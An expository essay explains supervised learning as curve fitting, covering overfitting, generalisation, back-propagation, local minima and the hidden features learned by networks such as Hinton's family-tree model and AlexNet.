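# Supervised learning as curve fitting: how labelled examples produce internal representations, and what a good fit does not guarantee

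## Labelled examples, models and what it means to fit them

Supervised learning is a way of making a computer program that turns inputs into outputs without anyone writing the rule by hand. Developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, then adjust the program until it reproduces those outputs. A spam filter can be trained on emails that users have marked as spam or left unmarked, and a price estimator on houses and their sale prices. Scientists have fitted curves to measurements in much the same way since the early nineteenth century. The methods are similar enough that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has dismissed the achievements of modern neural networks as curve fitting.

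Surprisingly, neural networks differ from the older curves in that they form structured internal representations while they fit their data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recall in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theorists first asked which functions a model can express and when learning from a finite sample carries over to new cases, and recognised these representations only later.

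### Examples, parameters and loss

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and the label y is the output that the model should give for it. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that "supervised" refers only to the availability of these labels. A model is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. For a straight line, f(x; θ) = ax + b, and θ is the pair (a, b). Choosing a line determines the family of functions, and the values of a and b pick one function from that family.

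A loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. For numerical labels, the usual choice is the squared loss, (f(x; θ) − y)². The training error is the average loss over the examples used for fitting. Fitting a model means looking for parameters that make this average small.

Suppose five examples have inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The true rule is y = x, and four of the labels follow it, but the label at 0 is 0.5 instead of 0.

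Because the inputs add up to zero, the slope of the least-squares line is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 10/10 = 1, and its height at x = 0 is the average label, 0.5/5 = 0.1. The line is therefore x + 0.1. It misses four labels by 0.1 and the fifth by 0.4. The squared misses add up to 0.2, so the training error, which is their average, is 0.04, the lowest any straight line can achieve on these examples.

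A more flexible curve does. The product (x² − 1)(x² − 4) is zero at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and equals 4 at x = 0. Divide it by 4, multiply by 0.5, and the result is a correction that adds exactly 0.5 at the bad point and nothing at the other four:

f(x) = x + 0.5(x² − 1)(x² − 4)/4

This degree-4 polynomial passes through all five points, so its training error is zero. Judged by the training data alone, it is a better fit than the line.

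At x = 1.5, where the truth is 1.5, the line gives 1.6 and the polynomial gives about 1.23. At x = 3, where the truth is 3, the line gives 3.1 and the polynomial gives 8. These are failures of quite different sizes, and the reason is where the inputs lie. Between −2 and 2 the five points hold the polynomial down, and it never strays more than 0.5 from the truth. Beyond them nothing holds it, and the x⁴ term takes over: at x = 10 the prediction is 1,198. (A penalty on the higher terms would tame it.)

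The line predicts well at x = 3 because the true rule happens to stay straight. If the rule had gone flat at 2, all five training examples would have been the same, but the line's prediction of 3.1 would have been wrong by 1.1. Predictions inside the range of the data (interpolation in the everyday sense) depend on the neighbouring points, while predictions outside it depend almost entirely on the form of the model.

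### New examples, and where they come from

The training error is something one can compute. What people want to be small is the expected error: the average loss over all the new examples that the model might meet. Nobody can compute that directly, because it depends on a distribution that nobody has in hand. Hardt and Recht tie the two together with an identity that is trivial as algebra:

expected error = training error + (expected error − training error)

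The term in brackets is the generalisation gap. Both terms must be small for the expected error to be low, so a small gap is not enough by itself. Hardt and Recht point out that a model that outputs 0 for every input generalises perfectly well but is almost always useless.

If new inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and have correct labels, the line's expected error is 0.01 and the polynomial's is about 0.083. The polynomial's gap is therefore also about 0.083, while the line's is negative, at −0.03, because one of the five training labels is wrong and none of the new ones are. If the new labels also had random mistakes that averaged to zero, both expected errors would rise by the same amount and the line's would still be lower.

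The polynomial overfits, meaning that it fits the training data very well but new data less well. *1.1 Example*, a page of study notes on polynomial fitting, describes a better-known case, in which curves of increasing degree are fitted to noisy points from a sine wave. The curves of degree 0 and 1 are too simple to follow the wave, and the curve of degree 9 fits the points excellently but oscillates wildly between them. The simple curves underfit, so their training error and expected error are both high.

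Practitioners estimate the expected error by holding back some labelled examples as a test set and computing the average loss on them. This average, the test error, is a fair estimate only if the test set plays no part in building the model. Someone who tries two hundred models and keeps the one with the best test score has, in effect, fitted to the test set. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, warn against using the test set for any decision about the model and recommend a separate validation set for those decisions.

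All of this assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Textbooks abbreviate this assumption to "i.i.d." Hardt and Recht illustrate it with a sample of American voters, where each draw would pick one eligible voter uniformly at random. Real surveys fall short of that because some people are unreachable and others decline to answer. It is also hard to say what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be.

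Still, the i.i.d. assumption makes it possible to prove guarantees, and one of the oldest is for the perceptron, a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. The perceptron changes its parameters only when it gets an example wrong or nearly wrong. If some flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, it makes at most m = (2 + D²)/γ² corrections in all, where D is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the best boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the perceptron trains on all but one of n + 1 examples. If it would never have made a correction on the omitted example, leaving that example out doesn't change the final parameters, so the perceptron still classifies it correctly. At most m of the n + 1 examples can need a correction, so at most m can be misclassified when left out. Under the i.i.d. assumption, a new example is interchangeable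 with the omitted one, so the chance of a mistake on it is at most m/(n + 1), with m averaged over possible samples. If that average is 50 and n is 9,999, the chance is at most 0.5%.

This argument depends on the examples being interchangeable. If the source of the training data only produces inputs between −2 and 2, it cannot produce x = 3, so neither the theorem nor a test set from the same source gives any information about the model's error there.

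Duarte and colleagues show that, with squared loss, the function with the lowest possible expected error gives the average label for each input. If the label at x = 0 were always 0.5, both in the training set and outside it, the best function by this measure would pass through 0.5. A function that fits the labels well is therefore correct only to the extent that the labels are.

### A neural network as a curve

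A neural network is also a function f(x; θ), with many more parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers u, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a non-linear function σ to every entry, which gives σ(Wu + b). The result is the input to the next layer. The parameters θ are the weights and biases of all the layers. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

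The units between input and output are hidden units. Three of them are enough for the five points:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(−x)

f(x) = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − h₃

At x = 0 the hidden units have the values 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 0.5, matching the label. The network also fits the other four points exactly. It has ten parameters (a weight and a bias for each hidden unit, three output weights and an output bias of zero), twice the number of examples. Its curve is made of straight pieces and follows the correct line except for a small triangular bump at the bad point.

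| Model | Parameters | Training error | Output at 1.5 | Output at 3 | Expected error, inputs from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Degree-4 polynomial | 5 | 0 | 1.23 | 8 | 0.083 |
| Three-unit network | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.042 |

The table shows that two models can agree on every training example but differ by 5 at x = 3, and that you can't tell which is worse by counting their parameters. It isn't evidence that networks extrapolate well, because these weights were hand-picked for easy arithmetic and training could well end at others that fit the five labels just as exactly.

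Without the non-linear function, each hidden unit would be a straight line in x, and a weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line, so the extra units would add nothing. With it, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. Shiu (2024), in *PHY 835*, a lecture course on machine learning in physics, adds that the number of units needed may be impractically large, and that a deep network, one with several hidden layers, can produce more straight pieces from the same number of parameters. These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

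The labels specify an output of 0.5 at x = 0, but not the individual values of h₁, h₂ and h₃. Those values, (1, 0, 0), are the network's representation of that input.

### Classes instead of numbers

Many labels are categories. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a particle detector, where the input is a list of energy readings from the sensors and the label is "electron" or "proton". Counting mistakes is a poor loss for a method that works by small adjustments, because the count stays the same as the parameters change slightly and then jumps. Classifiers therefore produce probabilities. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

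The loss is then the cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. With natural logarithms it is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The function with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the probability of each class for each input under the distribution that produced the training data. Physicists often train on equal numbers of signal and background events although real signals are rare, and Duarte and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities are inaccurate for real data unless someone corrects them.

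### Next-word prediction and reinforcement learning

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude begins as a classifier of this kind. Its input is a stretch of text, its classes are the entries of a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the label is the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the standard example "The quick brown fox", for which the label is "jumps" and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "jumps". If each word is a token, the full sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives eight labelled examples, or nine if a special marker is added at the start so that the first word is also a label. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes the similarity between this formula for the loss and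 the one used for classifying images.

No one has to write these labels, because the text already contains them. Most authors therefore call the method self-supervised, and some textbooks list it separately from supervised learning. The fitting is the same, and only the source of the labels differs. Without hand labelling, training sets can be enormous. *Large Language Models* (2025), a survey for physicists, gives the usual size as 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens.

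Two features of the five-point example carry over in altered form. The examples are not independent, because the label "jumps" becomes part of the input for the next example. The label is also just the word some writer used, which need not be the only good continuation or a true one. By the same reasoning as for particles, the ideal model under this loss reproduces the frequencies with which words follow one another in the training text, including its errors.

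Reinforcement learning does not use labels. The model, usually called an agent, chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, a single number for how well things went. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats this as a weaker form of supervised learning, in which the model still has to connect inputs to outputs but gets no explicit target. Suppose a language model answers a sum and a checker returns 0. The 0 means the answer was wrong, but it doesn't identify the correct answer, which a labelled example would have included.

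Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common late stage in training language models, the rewards come from a second model, which developers fit to human judgements that serve as labels.

Reinforcement learning differs more deeply in where its data come from. A supervised learner trains on a collection that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning the data come from the agent's interaction with its environment, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) stresses, so an update that changes how the agent acts also changes the situations it meets. The data distribution therefore shifts as the parameters change, and the i.i.d. assumption fails from the outset. One partial remedy is experience replay, which Bista (2026) discusses in connection with this assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent stores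 its past steps and trains on random draws from them, which makes the data a little more like a fixed set of examples.

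## How training adjusts the parameters

The least-squares line through the five points came from a formula. Neural networks have no such formula, because their weights multiply one another and pass through non-linear functions. Training therefore has to reach a good fit through many small corrections, almost always using some form of gradient descent.

### Gradient descent

Each parameter has a partial derivative, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its own derivative:

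new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that the developer chooses.

For the line ax + b and the five points, the derivatives of the training error with respect to a and b are 4a − 4 and 2b − 0.2. If a and b both start at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the first step gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.02. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error in a and 20% of that in b, so after ten steps the line is about 0.994x + 0.089, close to the best line, x + 0.1. A somewhat larger learning rate gets close sooner. Above 0.5, however, each step overshoots the best slope by more than the previous step missed it, and the error grows without limit.

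The training error of a line, plotted against its slope and intercept, forms a bowl with one lowest point. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate is sure to find the best weights on such a surface. This guarantee doesn't hold for a network with hidden units, because its error surface is not a bowl. Hidden units also make the derivatives harder to calculate.

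### Credit assignment

A label specifies what the output should be, but not what any hidden unit should do. When the output is too low, one hidden unit may be too weak or another too strong, and the label does not show which. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observe that deciding when the hidden units should be active amounts to deciding what they should represent.

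Perceptrons had feature detectors between input and output, but people set the detectors' input connections by hand, and training did not change those connections. By the 1980s some researchers were training the hidden units with an unsupervised rule, which did not ensure that the resulting features were useful for the task. Others used Boltzmann machines, networks of randomly behaving units that have to settle into equilibrium in two phases.

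A crude way to find the derivatives that always works is to increase one weight slightly, run the network again, note how much the loss changed, and repeat for the next weight. A network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for a single step of gradient descent. Back-propagation finds the same derivatives with one pass forwards and one pass backwards.

### Back-propagation

Write zⱼ for the total input to unit j and hⱼ for its output. The forward pass computes, layer by layer,

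zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢhᵢ  and  hⱼ = σ(zⱼ)

where i runs over the units that feed unit j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j. A bias is just the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. For one example, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors at the output units:

E = ½ Σⱼ (hⱼ − yⱼ)²

The 1986 paper uses other letters, but its backward pass amounts to four equations:

1. For an output unit: ∂E/∂hⱼ = hⱼ − yⱼ
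2. For any unit: ∂E/∂zⱼ = ∂E/∂hⱼ × σ′(zⱼ)
3. For a weight: ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂zⱼ × hᵢ
4. For a unit one layer down: ∂E/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂zⱼ × wⱼᵢ

Equation 4 solves the credit assignment problem well enough for gradient descent. A hidden unit affects the loss only through the units it feeds, so its derivative is the sum of theirs, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. Once the derivatives for one layer are known, the same equations give those for the layer below, and so on down to the input. These equations apply the chain rule from calculus. Working down from the output saves computation because each derivative is computed once and reused for every weight and unit beneath it.

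The method needs a σ with a usable slope, σ′. The perceptron's units jump from off to on at a threshold, so their slope is infinite at the jump and zero everywhere else. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope, h(1 − h), is never more than 0.25. A derivative passing back through ten layers of such units therefore shrinks to about a millionth of its size or less, unless large weights make up for it. ReLU units avoid this shrinkage because their slope is 1 when they are on and 0 when they are off.

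### One step with numbers

One example is a network with one input, two ReLU hidden units without biases, and an output that is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. The input is 2 and the label is 1.5. The input weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the hidden units have the values 1 and 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss is ½(0.5 − 1.5)² = 0.5.

The next step is to compute the derivatives backwards, starting from the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so raising the output would lower the loss. Multiplying −1 by the two hidden values gives the derivatives for the output weights, −1 and −0.5. Multiplying −1 by the two output weights gives the derivatives for the hidden units, −1 and +1. Both hidden units are on, so their slope is 1, and multiplying their derivatives by the input gives −2 and +2 for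 the input weights.

| Weight | Before | Derivative | After one step, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first unit | 0.5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Input to second unit | 0.25 | +2 | 0.05 |
| First unit to output | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Second unit to output | −1 | −0.5 | −0.95 |

The hidden units now have the values 1.4 and 0.1. The new output is 1.54 − 0.095 = 1.445, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.0015.

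Both hidden units received the same input, and the label gave no target for either. But the step strengthened the first unit's response and reduced the second's almost to zero, because the first unit raises the output and the second lowers it. Small differences like this accumulate over many examples, which is how units come to perform different functions.

The step also succeeded partly by luck. A derivative is accurate only for tiny changes. If these four derivatives had held over the whole step, the loss would have fallen by 0.925, but it was only 0.5 to begin with. With a learning rate of 0.3, the output would have jumped to 2.86 and the loss would have risen to 0.92. The second unit's input weight would have become −0.35, which turns the unit off for every positive input. Its slope would then be zero, so this example could no longer change the unit's weights.

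### What it costs and who found it

Rumelhart and colleagues note that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. More generally, Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that computing the gradient of any function built from simple operations takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, however many variables it has. The multiple is 3 if one counts only multiplications in polynomial calculations. The result depends on the loss being a single number, because computing separate derivatives for each of m outputs can take about m times as much computation. The backward pass needs the values that the forward pass computed, so the computer must either store them or recompute some of them.

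Numerical analysts call the method "reverse mode", and Griewank finds that people in several fields suggested it from the late 1960s on, if not earlier. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 while working on rounding errors. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and he never promoted them as a way to compute gradients with little computation. Ostrowski used the method for models of chemical processes, and Bert Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient required much more computation than the function itself.

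Paul Werbos has the main earlier claim to backpropagation for neural networks. According to a historical essay, *backstory of backpropagation*, he had the algorithm in 1971 but could not get it published until around 1982. According to the same essay, Linnainmaa had it first, but his work had little influence on neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. The mathematics therefore predates the 1986 paper, whose contribution was to show, with small networks that detected symmetry and completed family trees, that the method could produce useful hidden features.

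### Starting weights, batches, momentum and decay

If both hidden units in the worked example had started with input weight 0.5 and output weight 0.5, they would have had the same value and received the same derivatives. Every step would have changed them identically, so they would have remained copies of each other. Training therefore starts from small random weights. For one of their networks, Rumelhart and colleagues drew them uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.3. In wide networks the right size depends on the width, because a sum of n independent random terms grows roughly as √n. The standard rule, as Simon and colleagues describe it, scales the starting weights in proportion to 1/√n, so that the total input to a unit neither grows very large nor shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider.

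In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues added up the derivatives over all the training examples before changing any weight. That was practical for a task with 64 possible inputs, but with a million examples, each step would need a million forward and backward passes. Modern training instead uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random selection of examples. With batches of 100, one pass through the million examples gives 10,000 steps instead of one. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out to zero, and making the batch four times as large halves the noise's typical size. Rumelhart and colleagues had already noted that changing the weights after every example stays very close to true gradient descent if the learning rate is small.

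Loss surfaces often contain long ravines, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently. Plain gradient descent bounces between the sides unless the steps are tiny, and tiny steps make slow progress along the floor. Momentum adds a fraction α of the previous change to the current one:

Δw(t) = −η ∂E/∂w(t) + αΔw(t − 1)

With α = 0.9, momentum gradually lengthens the steps to ten times their usual size when the derivative stays the same from step to step, and shortens them to about half their usual size when its sign flips every time. The weights therefore move faster along the valley floor and swing less from side to side. Rumelhart and colleagues report that they reached the same solutions without momentum by using a smaller learning rate, but learning was much slower.

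Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In the family-tree network, Rumelhart and colleagues reduced each weight by 0.2% after every update. A weight that receives no other updates halves in about 350 steps, while one that helps to lower the loss settles where its gradient updates balance the decay. They did this to make the trained weights easier to interpret, since a weight's final size then indicates how useful it is. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the loss, much like the penalty that would have restrained the degree-4 polynomial.

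### Local minima and extra connections

A local minimum is a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although lower points exist elsewhere. If gradient descent settles in one, it stays there. Rumelhart and colleagues called this the most obvious drawback of their method but reported that it rarely mattered. They had found poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They argued that a few extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, which provide paths around the barriers.

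The evidence came from very small problems. One was exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the hundreds of runs that Rumelhart and colleagues describe in the 1985 report, training got stuck in a local minimum twice, both times in a version with only two hidden units. There the network answered two of the four input patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the others. Networks with more hidden units also needed fewer presentations on average, about 120 with thirty-two units compared with about 245 with two.

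Forty years after the remark about extra connections, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) measured their effect in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. A fixed network with 17 ReLU units supplied the labels, and a second network was trained to match it. They simulated 10,000 random starts for each size of the second network. With 17 hidden units, 13% of the runs reached the global minimum, the lowest point in the loss landscape. With 18 units, 59% did, and with 19 units, 99.6% did.

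In the failures, some of the learner's units pointed the opposite way from the units they should have matched, and the remaining units adjusted to compensate until the derivatives cancelled and the parameters stopped changing. One spare unit eliminated the traps with a single reversed unit, but traps with two or more could survive, and these account for the failures with 18 units. The 99.6% figure should be treated with some caution, because another set of runs in the same paper gives 77.5% for plain gradient descent with 19 units, and 99.5% when the output weights are trained as well. The setting is also idealised, with normally distributed inputs and effectively unlimited data, but the results still support the 1986 explanation quite directly.

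Size also helps for other reasons. A network with 17 hidden units has about 360 trillion equally good versions of any solution in which the units all differ, because reordering the units doesn't change the output. Training has to find only one of them. Simon and colleagues describe a further simplification in extremely wide networks. Under the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves as a linear function of its parameters, so the squared loss is a bowl again, as it was for the line. This explains why training works in such networks, but ordinary networks often train differently.

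Mathematicians have also proved that some models have no bad local minima. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) lists several such results for networks with more parameters than they need. These results all depend on certain assumptions. The paper also lists a counter-example in which problems of practical interest do have bad local minima.

Training can be infeasible even without bad minima. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs in a particular subset are 1. A small network can represent any parity function exactly, and Rumelhart and colleagues tried the problem with up to eight inputs. But gradient descent on the full data relies on averages over the data, known to limited precision, and no method of this kind can efficiently learn every parity function as the number of inputs grows.

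Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study this in tree tensor networks, a simplified model whose nodes multiply together the signals from the branches below them. They prove that for every target the model can represent, including parity, a local minimum is also a global one, provided the weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute. They therefore suggest that the difficulty comes from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some path still leads down. At one half-learned point for parity with n inputs, moving a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. For 32 inputs and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

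They prove that the saddle is this flat, but not that the saddle is the reason parity is hard to learn. Either way, size and the absence of bad minima can't fully explain why large networks are easy to fit, because even with both, gradient descent can fail to learn a target in any reasonable time. The tasks people train networks on in practice must have some helpful property that parity lacks, but nobody has yet identified it.

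## Features that appear in hidden layers without being labelled

The roles that hidden units take on, which no label specifies, are easier to identify in a task whose structure people already know. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, chose family relationships. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the same family-tree network more briefly in their paper of that year.

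### Two families and 104 questions

There are two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in three generations. Their family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Colin, an English grandson, corresponds to Alfonso in the Italian family. Twelve relationships connect people within a family: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

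Each input is a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and the label marks everyone who fits, here Jennifer and Margaret. Of the 288 possible inputs, 104 have at least one answer. Rumelhart and colleagues describe these as 104 triples (person, relationship, person), but in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) count 112 triples because eight of the inputs have two answers. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 inputs and held back four.

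Each person has one input unit and each relationship has another, so a question activates two of the 36 input units. This code contains no information about what anyone is like, so Colin's input is no more similar to his sister's than to an Italian grandmother's. Hinton chose it to remove any cue that might suggest the right features.

The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups of six feed a central layer of twelve units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. The network has 576 weights, not counting biases. Information about Colin reaches the later layers only through the first six hidden units.

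Hinton ran 1,500 sweeps through the 100 training questions. By the end, every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other output unit was below 0.2.

### What the six units encoded

Because only one person unit is on at a time, the 24 weights into a hidden unit show how strongly each person excites it. Hinton identified the features from these weights. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belongs to. None of these properties appears in the inputs or the labels.

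Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar representations. The later layers could therefore use much of the same computation for both families.

None of the six person units encoded sex. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman, whoever's aunt she is, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the six relationship units was entirely devoted to predicting the sex of the answer. Hinton argues that including a relationship like "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex. Training produces features that help with the questions asked, and these need not be the ones that a person describing the family would mention first.

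The features are useful because the central layer can combine them. The lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, give the example that if the input person is in generation 3 and the relationship requires an answer one generation up, then the answer is in generation 2. Hinton calls a rule like this a micro-inference. It narrows the answer for 16 of the 104 questions (those about the parents, uncles and aunts of the four grandchildren), and other such rules narrow it further.

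The narrow layer doesn't force the network to find such features, because five units that are either on or off have 32 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code. But with arbitrary codes, the central units would have to store 100 unrelated facts. Gradient descent also pulls the codes of similar people together. Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, uncles and aunts, so the labels for many of their questions are the same, and back-propagation returns similar derivatives for their weights. This can't be why Colin's code resembles Alfonso's, since the two share no answers. Their similarity probably comes from the central layer, where rules that work for one family also work for the other if the codes match.

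### The four held-out questions

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. The network answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. The outputs were less clear-cut than on the training questions.

He argues that no method relying on direct correlations between inputs and outputs could have done this. Suppose "Who is Colin's mother?" is one of the held-out questions, and the answer is Victoria. In training, Colin's input unit was on when the answer was James, Charlotte, or one of his uncles and aunts, but never when it was Victoria. The correlation between Colin and Victoria is therefore negative and counts against the right answer. "Has-mother" doesn't identify Victoria either, because six women in the two trees are mothers. The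 network can use the regularity that leads to Victoria only once it describes people by something other than their names.

Seven right answers out of eight is still weak evidence, and some of the questions are easier than they seem. Someone who knows only that Colin is English has three possible mothers to choose from, although Hinton and colleagues later described about three-quarters correct as good for a 24-way choice. Nationality and relationship alone determine the answer to 24 of the 104 questions, because the English family has only one nephew, one niece, one pair of uncles and one pair of aunts.

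Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, object that Hinton's test items were unsuitable and that he had no control condition to show that the network reasoned from one family to the other. Their experiments addressed both problems, and they report stronger evidence for his conclusion.

Other results suggest that the generalisation was real but fragile. Paccanaro and Hinton write that the network had trouble when more than four triples were missing from training. FOIL, a program that searches for explicit logical rules, got 78 of 80 held-out cases right over twenty repeats, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data. Methods other than neural networks could therefore find the structure too. An undated and unreviewed replication, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, averaged only 1.9 out of 4 over ten random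 starts. It is a poor guide to the original, because it used different hidden units, a different loss and a slightly different family, and four of its ten runs never fitted all their training questions. It found nationality, generation and branch again, but each was spread over several units.

### The symmetry detector

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network whose solution is simple enough to check by hand. The input is a row of six units, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when the row is symmetrical about its centre, as 011110 is. A single input unit carries no information about symmetry, so the network needs hidden units, and two were enough.

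After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the weights into the first hidden unit were approximately

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The second hidden unit has the same weights as the first, with the signs reversed. Within each unit, weights at mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted sum for any symmetrical row is zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit, which has a positive bias, turns on.

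Asymmetrical rows must not add up to zero. If the weights were all the same size, 100100 would add up to zero, because the 1s in the first and fourth positions would cancel. The trained weights have sizes of 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, which are close to the ratio 1:2:4, the place values of a three-digit binary number. No place value equals the sum or difference of the others, so the eight patterns on one side of the centre give eight different totals. Only a pattern's mirror image on the other side can cancel its total. The sum for any asymmetrical row is therefore clearly positive or clearly negative, and one of the two hidden units comes on and suppresses the output.

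Other ratios, such as 1:3:9, would also separate the patterns. But 1:2:4 uses the smallest weights that keep the weighted sum of every asymmetrical row at least a given distance from zero, which may be why training produced it.

Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution and were surprised that two hidden units always sufficed. They also warned that hidden units are rarely this easy to interpret, especially in a network with more of them than it needs. Every large network since then has had more than it needs.

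### Filters learned from photographs

In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin. Its training set was about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled only with the name of one of 1,000 categories.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its first hidden layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Suppose a filter covers three by three pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Its output is 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and its outputs at all positions form a map of where those edges are.

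First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so people can display each filter as a small picture. Some of AlexNet's filters look like striped patches at various angles, which researchers call Gabor filters, and others look like blobs of colour. None of the training labels were for edges or stripes. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) notes that many networks trained on natural images learn similar first-layer filters, whatever the dataset or task.

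Weights in later layers connect to other hidden units, so a picture of them means little. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to picture the part of an image that activates a hidden unit. Researchers run an image through the network, choose one active hidden unit and set every other activation in its layer to zero. They then work back through the layers, applying the same filters in reverse and using a record of which positions were strongest on the forward pass. The resulting pictures suggest a progression from edges to textures and then to parts of objects, such as dogs' faces.

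It is easy to read too much into these pictures. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies as a major limitation that authors usually interpret the pictures by looking at them and deciding what they see. If a unit responds to nine photographs of dogs' faces, the feature could be a dog's face, two dark spots above a third, or a certain texture of fur. Telling these apart requires images that have one property without the others.

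### Moving layers to another task

Transfer experiments avoid the problem of interpretation by testing whether a layer is useful for another task. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* measured this layer by layer. The researchers trained a network on task A, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on task B. In the main comparison, A and B were two random halves of the ImageNet categories. The copied layers are general if the new network does as well on B as one trained on B from the start. Worse performance may mean that they are too specialised for A.

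The network may also do worse because layers that train together adjust to each other, and new upper layers may fail to find that arrangement again on top of frozen lower ones. To detect this, the researchers also copied layers from the network for A and retrained the rest on A itself. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) explains that when the task hasn't changed, a loss of accuracy can't come from specialisation and must come from splitting layers that depended on each other.

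Later layers were more specialised, as expected, but splitting a network in the middle also did unexpected damage. Features transferred less well when the tasks were less similar, though even features from a very different task could be better than random ones.

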